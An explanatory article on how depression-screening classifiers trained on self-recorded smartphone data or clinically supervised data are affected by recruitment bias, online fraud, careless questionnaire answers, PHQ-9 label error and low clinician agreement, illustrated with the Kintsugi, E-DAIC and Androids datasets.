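# Mental-health classifiers trained on unsupervised smartphone data or clinically supervised data: how noise and label quality change reliability

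## What "unsupervised" and "clinically supervised" data are

A mental-health classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates from a sample of a person's behaviour whether they are likely to have a condition such as depression. The sample may be speech, video of the face, or smartphone records of movements and habits. Depression is the usual target, and speech is the signal with the most evidence. Developers mostly intend these models for screening, which identifies people who should see a clinician, who then makes any diagnosis.

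In unsupervised collection, people record themselves, usually on their own phones, with no clinician or researcher present. In clinically supervised collection, clinical or research staff run the session under a protocol, in person or by video. Both kinds of data contain errors, in the recordings and in the answers attached to them, and these errors limit the reliability of classifiers trained on the data.

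In unsupervised data collection, nobody watches the person make the recording. This is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", in which algorithms look for patterns in data without any answers to learn from. Screening models almost always use supervised learning, which trains them on examples that come with answers, even when the recordings were made unsupervised.

### From a recording to a score

Software first turns the sound into numbers. *The Androids Corpus* (Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli, 2023) describes a simple method. The software cuts each recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and computes 32 numbers for each window, which capture loudness, pitch, phonetic content and how these change. A neural network then classifies each stretch of 128 windows, a little over a second of speech, as depressed or not. The whole recording gets the label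 that the majority of its stretches received. A minute of speech yields about 6,000 windows and about 90 classifications. These measurements can reflect depression because it changes how people talk. In this corpus, patients took 52.9 seconds on average to read a short fable aloud, compared with 47.4 seconds for healthy participants.

Newer systems do not use hand-picked measurements. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026) adapts Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio, to depression. The adapted model takes 30 seconds or more of speech on any subject and returns a single number. For longer recordings, it scores each 30-second piece and averages the results.

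Phone-sensor readings go through the same stages. The phone logs location, movement and screen use. Software condenses the logs into daily figures, such as hours at home or the time of the last screen unlock. The model then maps a week of these figures to a score.

The score has no meaning until developers tie it to a label, the answer they want the model to reproduce. Abramenko and colleagues use a questionnaire total between 0 and 27 as the label. Their training procedure turns it into 27 yes-or-no questions about each recording, asking whether the total is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 27. The model must answer all the questions from one score, and every wrong answer adds a penalty. Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of the penalties, which pushes scores up for people with high totals and down for people with low ones.

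Developers then test the model on people whose data was not used in training. A speaker-disjoint split puts all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a model can score well by recognising voices from training. An external test, which is harder, uses a dataset that other people collected or that comes from another setting, and developers cannot retune the model for it.

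### Questionnaires and diagnostic interviews

The PHQ-9 is a nine-item depression questionnaire that people fill in themselves. For each symptom, such as low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep or tiredness, they mark how often it has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". The total ranges from 0 to 27. The PHQ-8 omits the item on suicidal thoughts, so its maximum is 24. Researchers usually count a total of 10 or more on either questionnaire as a positive screen.

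People can score 10 in very different ways. A new parent who marks 3 for sleep, 3 for tiredness, 2 for appetite and 2 for concentration reaches 10 without any low mood. But a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, and distress or impairment as a result. These criteria come from DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. In the SCID-5, a structured interview, a clinician works through them, follows up vague answers, considers other explanations such as drugs or physical illness, and judges whether each criterion applies.

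A structured interview by a trained clinician is the reference standard for depression, the best available way to establish whether someone has it. Label noise is disagreement between a dataset's labels and that standard. It can be random, as when someone answers a questionnaire carelessly, or systematic, as when one group of people habitually understates their symptoms.

Researchers use the terms "gold standard" and "ground truth" loosely. In *AVEC 2016*, the paper behind an influential depression-recognition competition, Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues (2016) call the SCID the gold standard for diagnosis but use the PHQ-8 as the competition's "ground-truth". *Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening* (2024) calls the PHQ-8 cutoff itself the "gold standard".

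### Measuring how well scores match labels

Suppose ten people take a voice test. Four are depressed and score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. Six are well and score 0.8, 0.65, 0.4, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1. The developers flag everyone who scores above 0.55.

Sensitivity is the share of ill people the test flags, in this case three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of well people it clears, four of six, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who are ill, three of five, or 60%. Negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who are well, four of five, or 80%.

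Predictive values depend on how common the illness is. If 1,000 people take the same test and 100 of them are depressed, it flags 75 of the 100 who are depressed and 300 of the 900 who are not. The positive predictive value falls to 20%, and the negative predictive value rises to 96%.

AUC summarises the ranking without any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen well one. The ten people make 24 pairs of one ill and one well person, and the ill person scores higher in 17 of them, for an AUC of 0.71. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

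A model can have a high AUC but poor sensitivity. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, report an AUC of 0.89 for a model that estimates PHQ-8 totals from interviews. At the usual cutoff of 10, its specificity is 0.90 and its sensitivity is 0.59. The model ranks people well, but its estimates fall too close to the middle of the scale, so many people just above the cutoff receive an estimate just below it. Developers can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other. Abramenko and colleagues report the point where sensitivity and specificity are equal, about 71% for their best models. Developers can also leave a middle band of scores unclassified, as Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) did in a study of an earlier voice tool from Kintsugi, the company where Abramenko and colleagues built theirs. People who score in that band get an indeterminate result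 and go on to an ordinary assessment.

These figures all depend on the label the testers used. A sensitivity of 75% against a questionnaire cutoff means the classifier identified 75% of the people who met that cutoff. Its sensitivity against a clinician's diagnosis may be higher or lower.

### Who controls the recording and who assigns the label

"Clinically supervised" can therefore describe the recording, where staff choose the room, the microphone and the questions, or the label, where a clinician decides who is depressed. Existing datasets and studies include all four combinations of supervised and unsupervised recordings and labels.

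The E-DAIC interview corpus, presented in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019), pairs controlled recordings with self-report labels. The Androids Corpus of Tao and colleagues contains recordings made in a clinical setting and labelled with clinical diagnoses. The training data of Abramenko and colleagues have neither. Kintsugi registered a pilot study that pairs recordings from participants' own devices with SCID-5 interviews.

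| | Questionnaire supplies the label | Clinician supplies the label |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or a fixed protocol control the recording | E-DAIC: 275 interviews, 73 hours, PHQ-8 | Androids: 228 recordings of 118 people, psychiatrists' DSM-5 diagnoses |
| Participants record on their own devices | Abramenko and colleagues: about 65,000 recordings, PHQ-9 | Kintsugi pilot: up to 500 people planned, SCID-5 by video |

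E-DAIC matters most because so much of the field relies on it and on DAIC-WOZ, the smaller corpus it extends. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a systematic review in which 73 of 131 performance estimates came from this family of data. The participants are American adults, some of them veterans, who answered online advertisements and flyers and were not selected by diagnosis. Each filled in the PHQ-8 and then talked to Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer operated by a hidden person in some sessions and by software alone in others. Ringeval and colleagues reasonably call the interviews "semi-clinical". Many later papers call them clinical interviews, which could easily lead a reader to think that a clinician had judged who was depressed. The labels come from the PHQ-8, so a model that does well on E-DAIC has learned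 to predict participants' own answers to a questionnaire they completed before the interview.

Published counts differ even for that label. Of the 56 people in the official test set, Tang and colleagues count 21 as positive at a cutoff of 10, while Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, state the same cutoff but count 17.

In the Androids Corpus, psychiatrists diagnosed 64 Italian patients by DSM-5 criteria. The researchers recorded participants in the consultation rooms of three mental health centres with an ordinary laptop microphone, to imitate a normal appointment, according to *The Relationship Between Speech Features Changes When You Get Depressed* (2023). *Depression Markers in Speech* (2026) reports that most earlier speech studies relied on self-assessment scores rather than psychiatrists' diagnoses. The clinical label is still broad, covering 22 people with major depressive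 disorder, 15 with bipolar disorder, and several smaller groups. The 54 healthy participants were recruited by word of mouth and had never had mental health problems, so their contrast with patients in treatment is sharper than it would be among people screened in a general practice.

Abramenko and colleagues asked people across the United States to record themselves on their own phone, tablet or laptop, talking for one to three minutes about a neutral subject, such as a favourite holiday or sport. Each recording is paired with the speaker's PHQ-9 total and a similar score for anxiety, and no clinician took part.

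The remaining combination is the rarest. In the Kintsugi pilot, participants answer three voice prompts and complete a SCID-5 over Zoom with a licensed psychologist or psychiatrist on the same day. The registry entry gives no results. Kintsugi also registered a larger study with the same design, for up to 1,000 adults. *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2024) is a similar published study. It used 550 speech samples from telephone interviews with 267 people in routine care, and SCID diagnoses under the older DSM-IV. An interviewer steers a telephone conversation but doesn't control the patient's handset or room, so supervision of the recording is a matter of degree.

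### Why researchers collect data each way

The obvious argument for unsupervised collection is scale. Abramenko and colleagues have more than 280 times as many recordings as Androids. A PHQ-9 takes a few minutes and needs no staff, whereas each participant in the Kintsugi pilot gives about two hours and may wait up to two weeks for a clinician licensed in the right state. Large models need many examples, and a small clinical sample may include only a few older men, for example, or a few people with a particular accent.

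Data from people's own devices are also collected under conditions similar to those in which many developers want to use their tools. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier speech research for consisting mostly of small studies in highly controlled settings. Collecting data outside the laboratory matters even more for phone sensors, because they track sleep and travel over a person's ordinary week.

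Supervised collection lets researchers prevent problems that are hard to fix afterwards. Staff know who is speaking, can repeat a failed recording, and can use the same microphone and task for everyone. They can also match the groups, as Tao and colleagues did for age, gender and education, so that a difference in voice is less likely to reflect a difference in schooling. A clinician can notice that someone has misunderstood a question, or that grief or a thyroid disorder explains the symptoms better. However, clinicians disagree with one another, and when the label comes from a questionnaire, as in E-DAIC, it doesn't benefit from their judgement even if the session was supervised.

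### When the data in use differ from the data in training

*Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* (Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2026) defines domain shift as a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Distribution shift, the more general term, can arise in the people, the signal or the meaning of the label.

The people a model is trained on can differ from the people it is used on, as when a developer recruits young adults through a social-media advertisement and a clinic then uses the model on retired patients. Older people's voices sound different from younger people's, whether or not they are depressed.

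The signal can shift within a day for one person, for instance if they record in a quiet bedroom in the morning and in a parked car over a Bluetooth headset at noon. Supervised data can shift too, and Jouaiti and Ma point out that clinical speech datasets often mix microphones, rooms and processing methods. E-DAIC contains a shift by design, since software alone ran every interview in the test set, while the training set also includes sessions with a hidden human operator.

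The label's meaning changes when a model trained to predict a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more is used in a clinic where staff read "positive" as "has major depression". The sleepless new parent may be a correct positive for the developer and a false alarm for the clinic. Even within one dataset, the cutoff can change who counts as depressed. Ishikawa and Duke score a Chinese corpus under three different thresholds on a clinician-rated severity scale, and each produces a different set of depressed people.

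Shifts in the data most affect models that rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't a sign of the illness. If a team records all its patients in a room with a humming ventilator and all its healthy volunteers in a quiet office, the hum predicts depression almost perfectly. A model can then pass every test on that team's data, even when no speaker appears in both the training and test sets, and still fail on recordings made in another building.

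## Recruiting and screening participants without a clinic

Researchers who recruit online never meet their participants, so the advert, the payment and the exclusion rules determine who ends up in the dataset. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, a 2025 study of Kintsugi's earlier voice tool by Mazur and colleagues, reports how many people the study lost at each stage of this process and the tool's results for different groups.

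### The Kintsugi study from sign-up to result

From February 2021 to July 2022, the team advertised on Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram for adults in the United States and Canada. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 online and answered the question "How was your day?" in English, speaking for at least 25 seconds into their own device. Eligible participants received $5. Young people and women signed up more readily, so the team ran extra adverts that pictured and targeted men and older people.

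The study enrolled 85,530 people. Staff reviewed the surveys one by one and removed incomplete, duplicate and fraudulent entries, such as those from outside the two countries. This stage removed 64,058 people, each of whom failed at least one eligibility criterion. Of the 21,472 who were left, 6,574 (31%) had sent unusable audio. The team analysed the remaining 14,898, or 17% of those who enrolled. The excluded 83% includes people who gave up halfway as well as fraudsters, but the paper doesn't give separate counts.

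About 70% of the final sample were women, and the median age was 34. Just over 45% scored above the PHQ-9 cutoff. Mazur and colleagues compare this with the 8.6% of Americans who have a major depressive episode, but that figure refers to a diagnosis rather than a PHQ-9 score. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) provides a closer comparison, reporting that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 and over score 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The proportion of positives in Kintsugi's sample was therefore about three and a half times that in the general population.

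The team trained a neural network on 10,442 people and evaluated it on the other 4,456. The network scores each recording from 0 to 1. The tool reports signs of depression for scores above 0.5631 and no signs for scores below 0.4449. It recommends further evaluation for scores in between, which 920 people (about 20%) received. Among the other 3,536, sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5%. The paper describes no separate test set, so these figures may be slightly too high if the team chose the thresholds using the same 4,456 people.

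The indeterminate results make a large difference to how many people above the cutoff the tool flags. If these people were as likely as anyone else to get an indeterminate result, the tool flagged about 57 of every 100, missed about 23 and gave no answer for the other 20. That assumption looks reasonable because, according to the study's supplement, the 920 people with indeterminate results had the same average PHQ-9 total as the whole evaluation group (9.7), and their totals were almost as widely spread. Indeterminate results therefore seem to go to people whose voices the model cannot interpret, including some who are severely depressed, rather than mainly to people with borderline symptoms.

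Kintsugi later defended an even higher rate. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a slide presentation on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, the company argues that 35% indeterminate results would be acceptable because fewer than 4% of primary care visits currently include any mental health screening. Usable answers for the other 65% would be a 15-fold increase. The argument assumes that every patient takes the voice test, and it counts wrong answers as usable.

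The tool also worked differently for women and men. It flagged 74.0% of the women above the cutoff but only 59.3% of the men. Mazur and colleagues suggest that either the model had too few men to learn from, or it learned to associate masculine voices with being well because depression is less common in men. The second explanation fits the specificity figures better. The tool cleared 83.9% of the men below the cutoff and 68.9% of the women, so it appears to give men lower scores whether or not they are depressed. Sensitivity and specificity add up to about 143 points for both sexes, which suggests that the model separates people above and below the cutoff about as well in men as in women, and that the shared threshold is too high for men. The results for people aged 60 and over follow the same pattern, with 63.4% sensitivity and 86.8% specificity.

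### Who volunteers

Online samples often have high rates of depression. In *Validation of the Brazilian Portuguese version of the Quick Inventory*, 49% of 8,825 people who answered an online survey scored above the PHQ-9 cutoff. In *Freely Generated Word Responses Analyzed With Artificial Intelligence Predict Self-Reported Symptoms*, the figure was 37% of 411 paid online workers, even after the researchers removed those who failed control questions.

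Self-selection is the simplest explanation, since people who suspect that they are depressed have more reason to respond to an advert about depression. But the study's subject isn't the full explanation, because *Failure to account for psychiatric symptoms* reports that volunteers for ordinary psychology experiments, whom researchers usually treat as healthy, also have more psychiatric symptoms than national samples.

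A surplus of depressed participants can help with training because it gives the model more varied cases, but the study's predictive values won't hold in a population where depression is rarer. The more serious problem is that volunteers may differ from other people in ways that affect their voices or recordings. Brody and Hughes found depression in 22.1% of people below the US poverty line and 7.4% of those in the highest income group. If poorer participants in an online sample use cheaper microphones, microphone quality could slightly predict the depression label, even without any change in the speaker's voice.

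### False entries and careless answers

Some entries in online studies don't come from eligible participants. *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research* reviews the main threats, including people who enter repeatedly for extra payment, people who lie about who they are, and automated programs. *Exposure to and Engagement With Digital Psychoeducational Content and Community* reports an online survey about maternal mental health that recruited nearly 600 real participants but also received more than 1,800 entries with nonsense email addresses and more than 2,000 with contradictory information.

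Payment and public links attract most of this fraud. *Managing Sophisticated Fraud in Online Research* (Mozaffarian, Norris and Kenney, 2025) describes a study of children's exposure to advertising. The researchers offered parents up to $70 and classed 89.2% of 3,561 responses as fraudulent. While they recruited only online, 31 of 879 responses (3.5%) came from eligible parents. When they switched to flyers in childcare centres and other local places, 147 of 228 did (64.5%). The study was not about depression, but Kintsugi recruited through the same kinds of channel.

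Collecting data over a longer period doesn't necessarily keep impostors out. *Lessons learned from the MOMENT study* reports that more than 99% of the first 411 responses were fraudulent, yet 265 of the 411 respondents registered in the study's app and submitted data over two weeks, possibly from a bank of programmed phones. *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* adds that AI agents can now complete surveys with answers that researchers may struggle to distinguish from a person's.

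A voice recording takes more effort to fake than a ticked box, but one person can record several times under different email addresses. Mazur and colleagues collected email addresses but, for privacy, no names or phone numbers, which makes repeat participants harder to find. Undetected repeats could put the same voice in both the training and the evaluation data. Abramenko and colleagues report that the training, validation and test sets of the larger Kintsugi dataset have no speaker in common, but the published counts for the three sets add up to 35,143 people, 686 more than the stated total of 34,457. This unexplained difference may be a counting error, or some people may be in more than one set.

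Careless answers from real participants push depression scores upwards. Someone who answers the PHQ-9 at random scores 13.5 on average and has an 88% chance of reaching the cutoff of 10. *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* explains that this creates bias because most people have few symptoms, so random answers produce higher scores than honest ones. If 13% of a population would honestly score 10 or more, and one participant in ten answers at random, the share who score 10 or more rises to about 21%, and more than 40% of them answered at random. A model trained on this sample learns to classify the voices of inattentive people as depressed.

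To measure the effect of quality checks, Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk)*, randomly assigned workers on Amazon's online job platform to four versions of the same survey. The first had no checks. The second asked for the US emergency number and the American name for an aubergine, to catch bots and people abroad. The third asked whether participants had ever done business in Latveria, a fictional country, and told them to choose particular answers to two other questions. The fourth combined all the checks. The average PHQ-9 total was 10.2 without checks, 8.5 with the location questions, 7.2 with the attention questions and 7.1 with both.

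In the strictest version, 210 people failed and 277 completed the survey. If those who failed would have answered at random, an unchecked sample would average about 9.9, close to the 10.2 that Agley and colleagues measured. They also note that inattentive people may really be more depressed. Both explanations could be partly right.

Random answering alone could explain Kintsugi's 45% only if more than 40% of participants had answered at random, which is about the share that failed the strictest checks on Amazon's platform. But Kintsugi's participants also had to talk for 25 seconds, and staff reviewed their surveys, so self-selection probably explains more of the excess than random answering does.

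Estimates of carelessness vary widely, and researchers were still arguing about them in October 2026. Gillan, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling biases in responding from substantive effects in computational psychiatry*, report that 8.3% of patients recruited through closed channels and under 1% of unpaid volunteers were inattentive. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Reply to Gillan et al*, found 24% in their online sample and argue that the lower figures result from weak detection. According to their model, a single question with an implausible answer catches only 39% of inattentive people. This is a fair objection to the exact figures, but even if the check used on the volunteers caught only 39%, under 3% of them would have been inattentive. How researchers recruit and pay people still seems to matter a great deal.

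Unpaid participants can also rush. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Individual Factors on Careless Responding*, analysed an unpaid online screening of 24,236 students at a Chinese medical university. They counted any PHQ-9 item answered in under two seconds as careless. After adjustment for age and other factors, women's share of careless items was nine or ten percentage points lower than men's. The two-second rule is crude because a healthy student can read a short item and honestly answer "not at all" in that time. Students with more education also had more "careless" answers, perhaps because they read faster.

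### When people are too unwell to take part

Depression itself can prevent people from providing data. RADAR-CNS, a European research programme, asked people with major depressive disorder to make two recordings every two weeks, one reading a fable aloud and one talking about what they were looking forward to in the coming week. In *Remote smartphone-based speech collection*, Dineley, Lavelle and colleagues (2021) invited 384 of these participants in Britain and Spain to take a survey about the experience, and 209 completed it.

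People with more severe depression felt less comfortable with both tasks, especially free speech. In the survey, 36 people said they had missed at least one recording because they hadn't seen the notification, 33 because of low mood and 19 because they forgot. Many also greatly overestimated how often they had recorded, so researchers cannot rely on participants' own accounts of what is missing. The survey probably understates the difficulties, because those who answered it had completed 44% of their free-speech recordings, compared with 26% for those who didn't. It measured comfort and reported obstacles, so it does not establish that people recorded less often in their worst weeks.

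In *Ecological Assessment of Transdiagnostic Clinical Symptoms in Serious Mental Illness*, Chung, Gillis and colleagues (2025) followed people's symptoms over time and found the opposite. They asked 56 outpatients with psychotic or mood disorders to complete a 32-item phone survey every day, and trained raters interviewed the patients each month. Participants completed slightly more surveys in the two weeks before an interview when their depression was worse than usual for them. Those who were more depressed overall completed neither more nor fewer surveys than others.

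This counterexample is useful but limited. The effect was very small, and its confidence interval almost included zero. The analysis included only completed interviews, so it left out periods when patients missed an interview because they were in hospital or acutely ill. Clinicians had referred all the participants, and 89% had at least some college education. Tapping answers on a screen is also easier than talking about the week ahead.

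Other studies point in different directions:

- In *Longitudinal Mood Monitoring and Classification of Self-Reported Mental Health Status Using Feels.ai*, a study of a mood-tracking app, users in the depression group were less active than the others.
- The team behind *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* found in its earlier work that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder took part more when their symptoms were mild.
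- *Within- and Between-Individual Compliance in Mobile Health* found no link between self-reported depression and missing survey answers, in a sample of people who were not patients.
- In *Smartphone-Based Self-Monitoring in First Episode Psychosis*, participants completed only 14.5% of daily assessments over a year. The researchers paid nothing for them and included people with severe symptoms.

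Developers therefore can't assume that missing data are harmless or always a sign of illness, and have to check in their own study. In a one-off study like Kintsugi's, the exclusion rules need the same attention. Mazur and colleagues note that depressed people speak more slowly and pause longer and more often. Someone who answers "How was your day?" with "Fine, just tired" fails the 25-second minimum and is excluded, though the short answer may be a symptom.

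### How clinics select people

Clinical datasets also have selection problems. To be in one, a person has to recognise that something is wrong, seek help, get an appointment and agree to take part. Brody and Hughes found that only 39.3% of people with a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more had received counselling or therapy from a mental health professional in the past year. The figure was 43.0% for women and 33.2% for men. A dataset of people in therapy would therefore leave out most of the people a screening tool needs to find, including a larger share of men than of women.

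Researchers often narrow the group further. *Multimodal Digital Phenotyping Study in Patients With Major Depressive Episodes* compared patients with healthy controls but left out inpatients and anyone with severe or psychotic depression. Other studies instead recruit mainly people who are clearly ill. The comparison group is usually very healthy, as in the Androids Corpus.

The choice of participants can make a model look much more accurate than it is, an effect known as spectrum bias. For example, a model might flag 90 of 100 people with severe depression, 60 of 100 with mild depression, 40 of 100 who have some symptoms but no depression, and 10 of 100 who have no symptoms. Across all 400 people, its sensitivity and specificity are both 75%. If the researchers recruit only the severely depressed and the symptom-free, the same model scores 90% on both. In a general practice, many patients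 belong to the two middle groups.

Kintsugi's errors are consistent with this. In the supplement, the median PHQ-9 total was 7 for people the tool wrongly flagged and 13 for those it missed. Excluding everyone who scored from 7 to 13 would have removed at least half of each kind of error, along with an unknown number of correct results. Because the sample covered the full range from 0 to 27, comparing the tool's accuracy directly with a higher figure from a study of patients and healthy volunteers is misleading.

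Online studies can have the same bias. *Development and Initial Validation of a Brief, Online Version* used an internet platform to recruit 218 people who reported a diagnosis of depression and 226 with no history of mental illness. To avoid this bias, researchers can invite everyone who comes to a clinic over a certain period, or everyone in a defined population, and assess them all in the same way.

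### What to check and what to publish

Researchers may gain more from changing how they recruit than from any check they run afterwards. Mozaffarian and colleagues took the detailed eligibility criteria off their flyers and rewrote the screening questions to make the right answers less obvious. However, local and closed recruitment takes time and loses some of the scale that makes online collection attractive.

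Fraud checks work better in combination. Of the responses that Mozaffarian and colleagues classed as fraudulent, 46.7% shared an internet address with another response, and 31.2% got a low score from a bot detector. Either check alone would have missed more than half. Honest participants can also share an address, since families and students often use the same network. For speech data, developers can run speaker-recognition software across the whole dataset to find the same voice under different names. Kintsugi's model already used the measurements needed for speaker recognition as inputs.

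Strict attention checks may remove people who are ill, because poor concentration is a symptom of depression. Developers should use several checks, record response times, and report the model's accuracy with and without the people who failed. They should also compare the PHQ-9 totals of people whose audio they rejected with those of people whose audio they kept. A higher average in the rejected group would suggest that the audio rules are removing depressed people. In longer studies, they can test whether the number of missing days alone predicts the label.

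The Kintsugi paper includes several of the figures that readers need to judge a sample like this, and lacks others.

| Figure | In Mazur and colleagues |
|---|---|
| People enrolled, excluded and analysed | Yes |
| Exclusions by reason | Only one total for eligibility and one for audio |
| PHQ-9 totals of people with rejected audio | No |
| Share who failed attention checks | No; the paper describes no such checks |
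| Number of indeterminate results | Yes, with the group's PHQ-9 totals |
| Accuracy by sex, age and ethnicity | Yes, with confidence intervals |
| Accuracy by level of symptoms | No, only typical totals for misclassified people |

Clinical studies should publish the same figures, along with how many patients they invited, how many refused, and where the healthy participants came from. Reporting accuracy by symptom level is especially important in these studies, because a single overall figure can hide that a study had almost no borderline cases.

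## Choosing a diagnostic label and measuring its error

After recruiting participants, researchers must decide which of them count as depressed. The label they choose determines what the model learns, and errors in the label limit how accurate the model can appear in a test. Researchers can choose from five kinds of label.

| Label | Who or what decides | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report questionnaire, such as the PHQ-9 | The participant | How often symptoms have bothered the person in the past two weeks |
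| Clinician-rated scale, such as the Hamilton scale | An interviewer who scores each symptom | How severe the symptoms are |
| Structured interview, such as the SCID-5 | A trained clinician who follows a set procedure | Whether the person meets the diagnostic criteria |
| Diagnosis in a health record | The clinician who happened to see the patient | Whether someone recognised depression and entered a code |
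| Language-model rating | Software that reads a transcript | How closely the person's words match a list of symptoms |

The structured interview is the reference standard, but few teams can afford one for every participant, so most large datasets use one of the other labels.

### The PHQ-9 against diagnostic interviews

*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) provides the best estimate of the PHQ-9's accuracy. It pooled the original records of 44,503 people from 100 studies. Everyone had completed the questionnaire and a diagnostic interview no more than two weeks apart, and 10% had major depression. In the 47 studies that used a semistructured interview, mostly the SCID, a cutoff of 10 correctly classified 85% of people with major depression (the sensitivity) and 85% of those without it. An earlier version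 of the analysis, with fewer studies, put sensitivity at 88%.

At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 people are depressed, the questionnaire correctly labels 85 of them as depressed but also gives that label to 135 people who are well. About 61% of the "depressed" group in the training data would then be well. If 400 of the 1,000 are depressed, the share falls to 21%.

Raising the cutoff to 15 or more increases specificity to 96%, which reduces false positives, but lowers sensitivity to 52%, so the label misses almost half of the people with major depression.

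The type of interview matters too. In a semistructured interview such as the SCID, the clinician can add questions and use judgement. In a fully structured one, the interviewer only reads a script. Levis and colleagues, in a conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, describe fully structured interviews as possibly more reliable but less valid. At a cutoff of 10, the PHQ-9's sensitivity was only 64% against fully structured interviews and 74% against the MINI, a short scripted interview. Negeri and colleagues argue that this is because the interviews diagnose depression in people whom a clinician would consider well, so the questionnaire appears to have missed them. Readers of a dataset with "interview-confirmed" labels should therefore check which interview the researchers used.

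The pooled figures apply to people who were not recruited from psychiatric services or because of their symptoms, and they varied a good deal between studies. Specificity was typically about 3 percentage points higher in men than in women, and 5 points higher in people aged 60 or over than in younger people. PHQ-9 labels therefore contain slightly more false positives among women and people under 60, and a model trained on them can reproduce this difference.

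### Depression scales and speech in the same patients

Bauer and colleagues compared three depression scales and a speech model with SCID diagnoses in the same people. All were current or former patients treated for major depression in a German inpatient clinic, and 28% of the 550 recordings came from someone who was depressed at the time. Clinicians score two of the scales, the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression and the QIDS-C.

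| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech model | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| Hamilton scale, above 7 | 83% | 62% | 73% |
| QIDS-C, above 5 | 87% | 61% | 74% |
| PHQ-9, above 9 | 66% | 80% | 73% |

The clinician-rated scales did no better overall than the questionnaire. They caught more of the depressed patients but also wrongly flagged more of the others, partly because their cutoffs were low. So a clinician's involvement doesn't by itself make a label more accurate.

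The PHQ-9 did much worse here than in the pooled studies. Many of these patients had recovered only partly, and for them a score of 9 or 11 is weak evidence of whether they still meet the criteria for a diagnosis. A developer who wants to monitor patients after treatment can't assume that a label that works tolerably in general practice will work as well for that group.

The speech model performed worst. At these rates, among 100 former patients of whom 30 have relapsed, it would miss 9 and wrongly flag 27, while the PHQ-9 would miss 10 and wrongly flag 14. Bauer and colleagues also trained models on the scales and speech together. Adding speech raised the average of sensitivity and specificity by one percentage point for each of the clinician-rated scales and left it at 73% for the PHQ-9. If the speech model's errors had been unrelated to the questionnaire's, and both sets of scores had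 been roughly bell-shaped, the combination should have reached about 77%. The shortfall is within the variation between test rounds, but the result doesn't support the idea that speech adds information the questionnaire lacks. The study tested only one type of model on telephone audio, and a newer one might do better.

### How often clinicians agree

Interviews are a good diagnostic standard only to the extent that the clinicians conducting them agree. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports how well clinicians agreed when the American Psychiatric Association tested this at eleven academic centres in the two countries before publishing DSM-5. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The paper reports their agreement as kappa, which is 0 when clinicians agree no more often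 than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Kappa for major depressive disorder was 0.28 across four sites, ranging from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 in Los Angeles. In the same trials, kappa for post-traumatic stress disorder was 0.67.

Clinicians at the Houston site agreed only weakly on major depression. They diagnosed it in about 36% of patients, so two of them would agree on 54% of patients by chance. The site's kappa of 0.25 corresponds to agreement on 65%. When one clinician diagnosed major depression, the other did so only about half the time.

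The trials were designed to be a hard test, taking patients as they came, including those with several disorders at once. David Kupfer, head of the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can change over several weeks, so a patient might be ill at one interview and better at the next. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from real change in the patient. The same applies to any dataset in which the recording and the interview are weeks apart.

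Diagnostic agreement is higher when reliability is tested under easier conditions. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* reports substantial agreement on depression under the World Health Organization's diagnostic guidelines, but according to *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*, both clinicians in those reliability studies attended the same interview. They heard the same answers, so the studies could not detect differences in what each would have asked. Agreement is also higher for severe cases. *Validity of the diagnosis of a single depressive episode* cites a kappa of 0.71 between hospital and research diagnoses of severe major depression.

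The structure of the interview seems to matter most. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* cites a kappa of at least 0.75 for major depression when two interviewers each used the SCID-5 with the same patient. With that kappa and Houston's rate of depression, the second interviewer would confirm about 84% of the first one's diagnoses instead of 52%. The patients were different, so not all of this gain comes from the interview, but the gain is still a strong reason to distinguish SCID-5 labels from "a psychiatrist's diagnosis".

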